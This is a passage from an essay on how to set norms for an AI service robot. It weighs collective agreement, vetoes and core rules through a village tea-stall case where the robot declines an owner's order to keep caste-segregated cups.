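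The third design requires the agreement of those affected. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried something similar by having about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a language model. The organisers favoured principles that had support across groups with different opinions, so one large group could not decide everything. In the village, however, Dalit families may be too few to count as a group, and they may work for the landowners who want the cups kept apart. If so, their silence at a meeting would not show that they agree.

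Giving everyone a veto would stop the majority from outvoting the minority, but the result would then depend on what the robot does when people disagree. If it keeps to existing custom, the landowners can preserve that custom by refusing every proposal. If it treats all customers alike until people agree on a reason not to, the Dalit man can secure equal treatment by refusing. It also helps to compare the burdens on each side. Under existing custom, the Dalit man faces a public insult every day, while equal treatment would require the other customers to drink from the same kind of cup as he does. A fair chairman could see which complaint is stronger even if the man were too frightened to speak.

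The designs are safer when combined. Core rules can forbid the robot to injure or degrade anyone, personal settings can cover food, forms of address and who hears bad news, and people can agree on the customs they have to share. The robot should then serve everyone at the stall from the same cups, even if its owner orders otherwise. It need not force the other customers to sit beside the Dalit man, because refusing to take part in an insult does not make it responsible for how the villagers treat each other.
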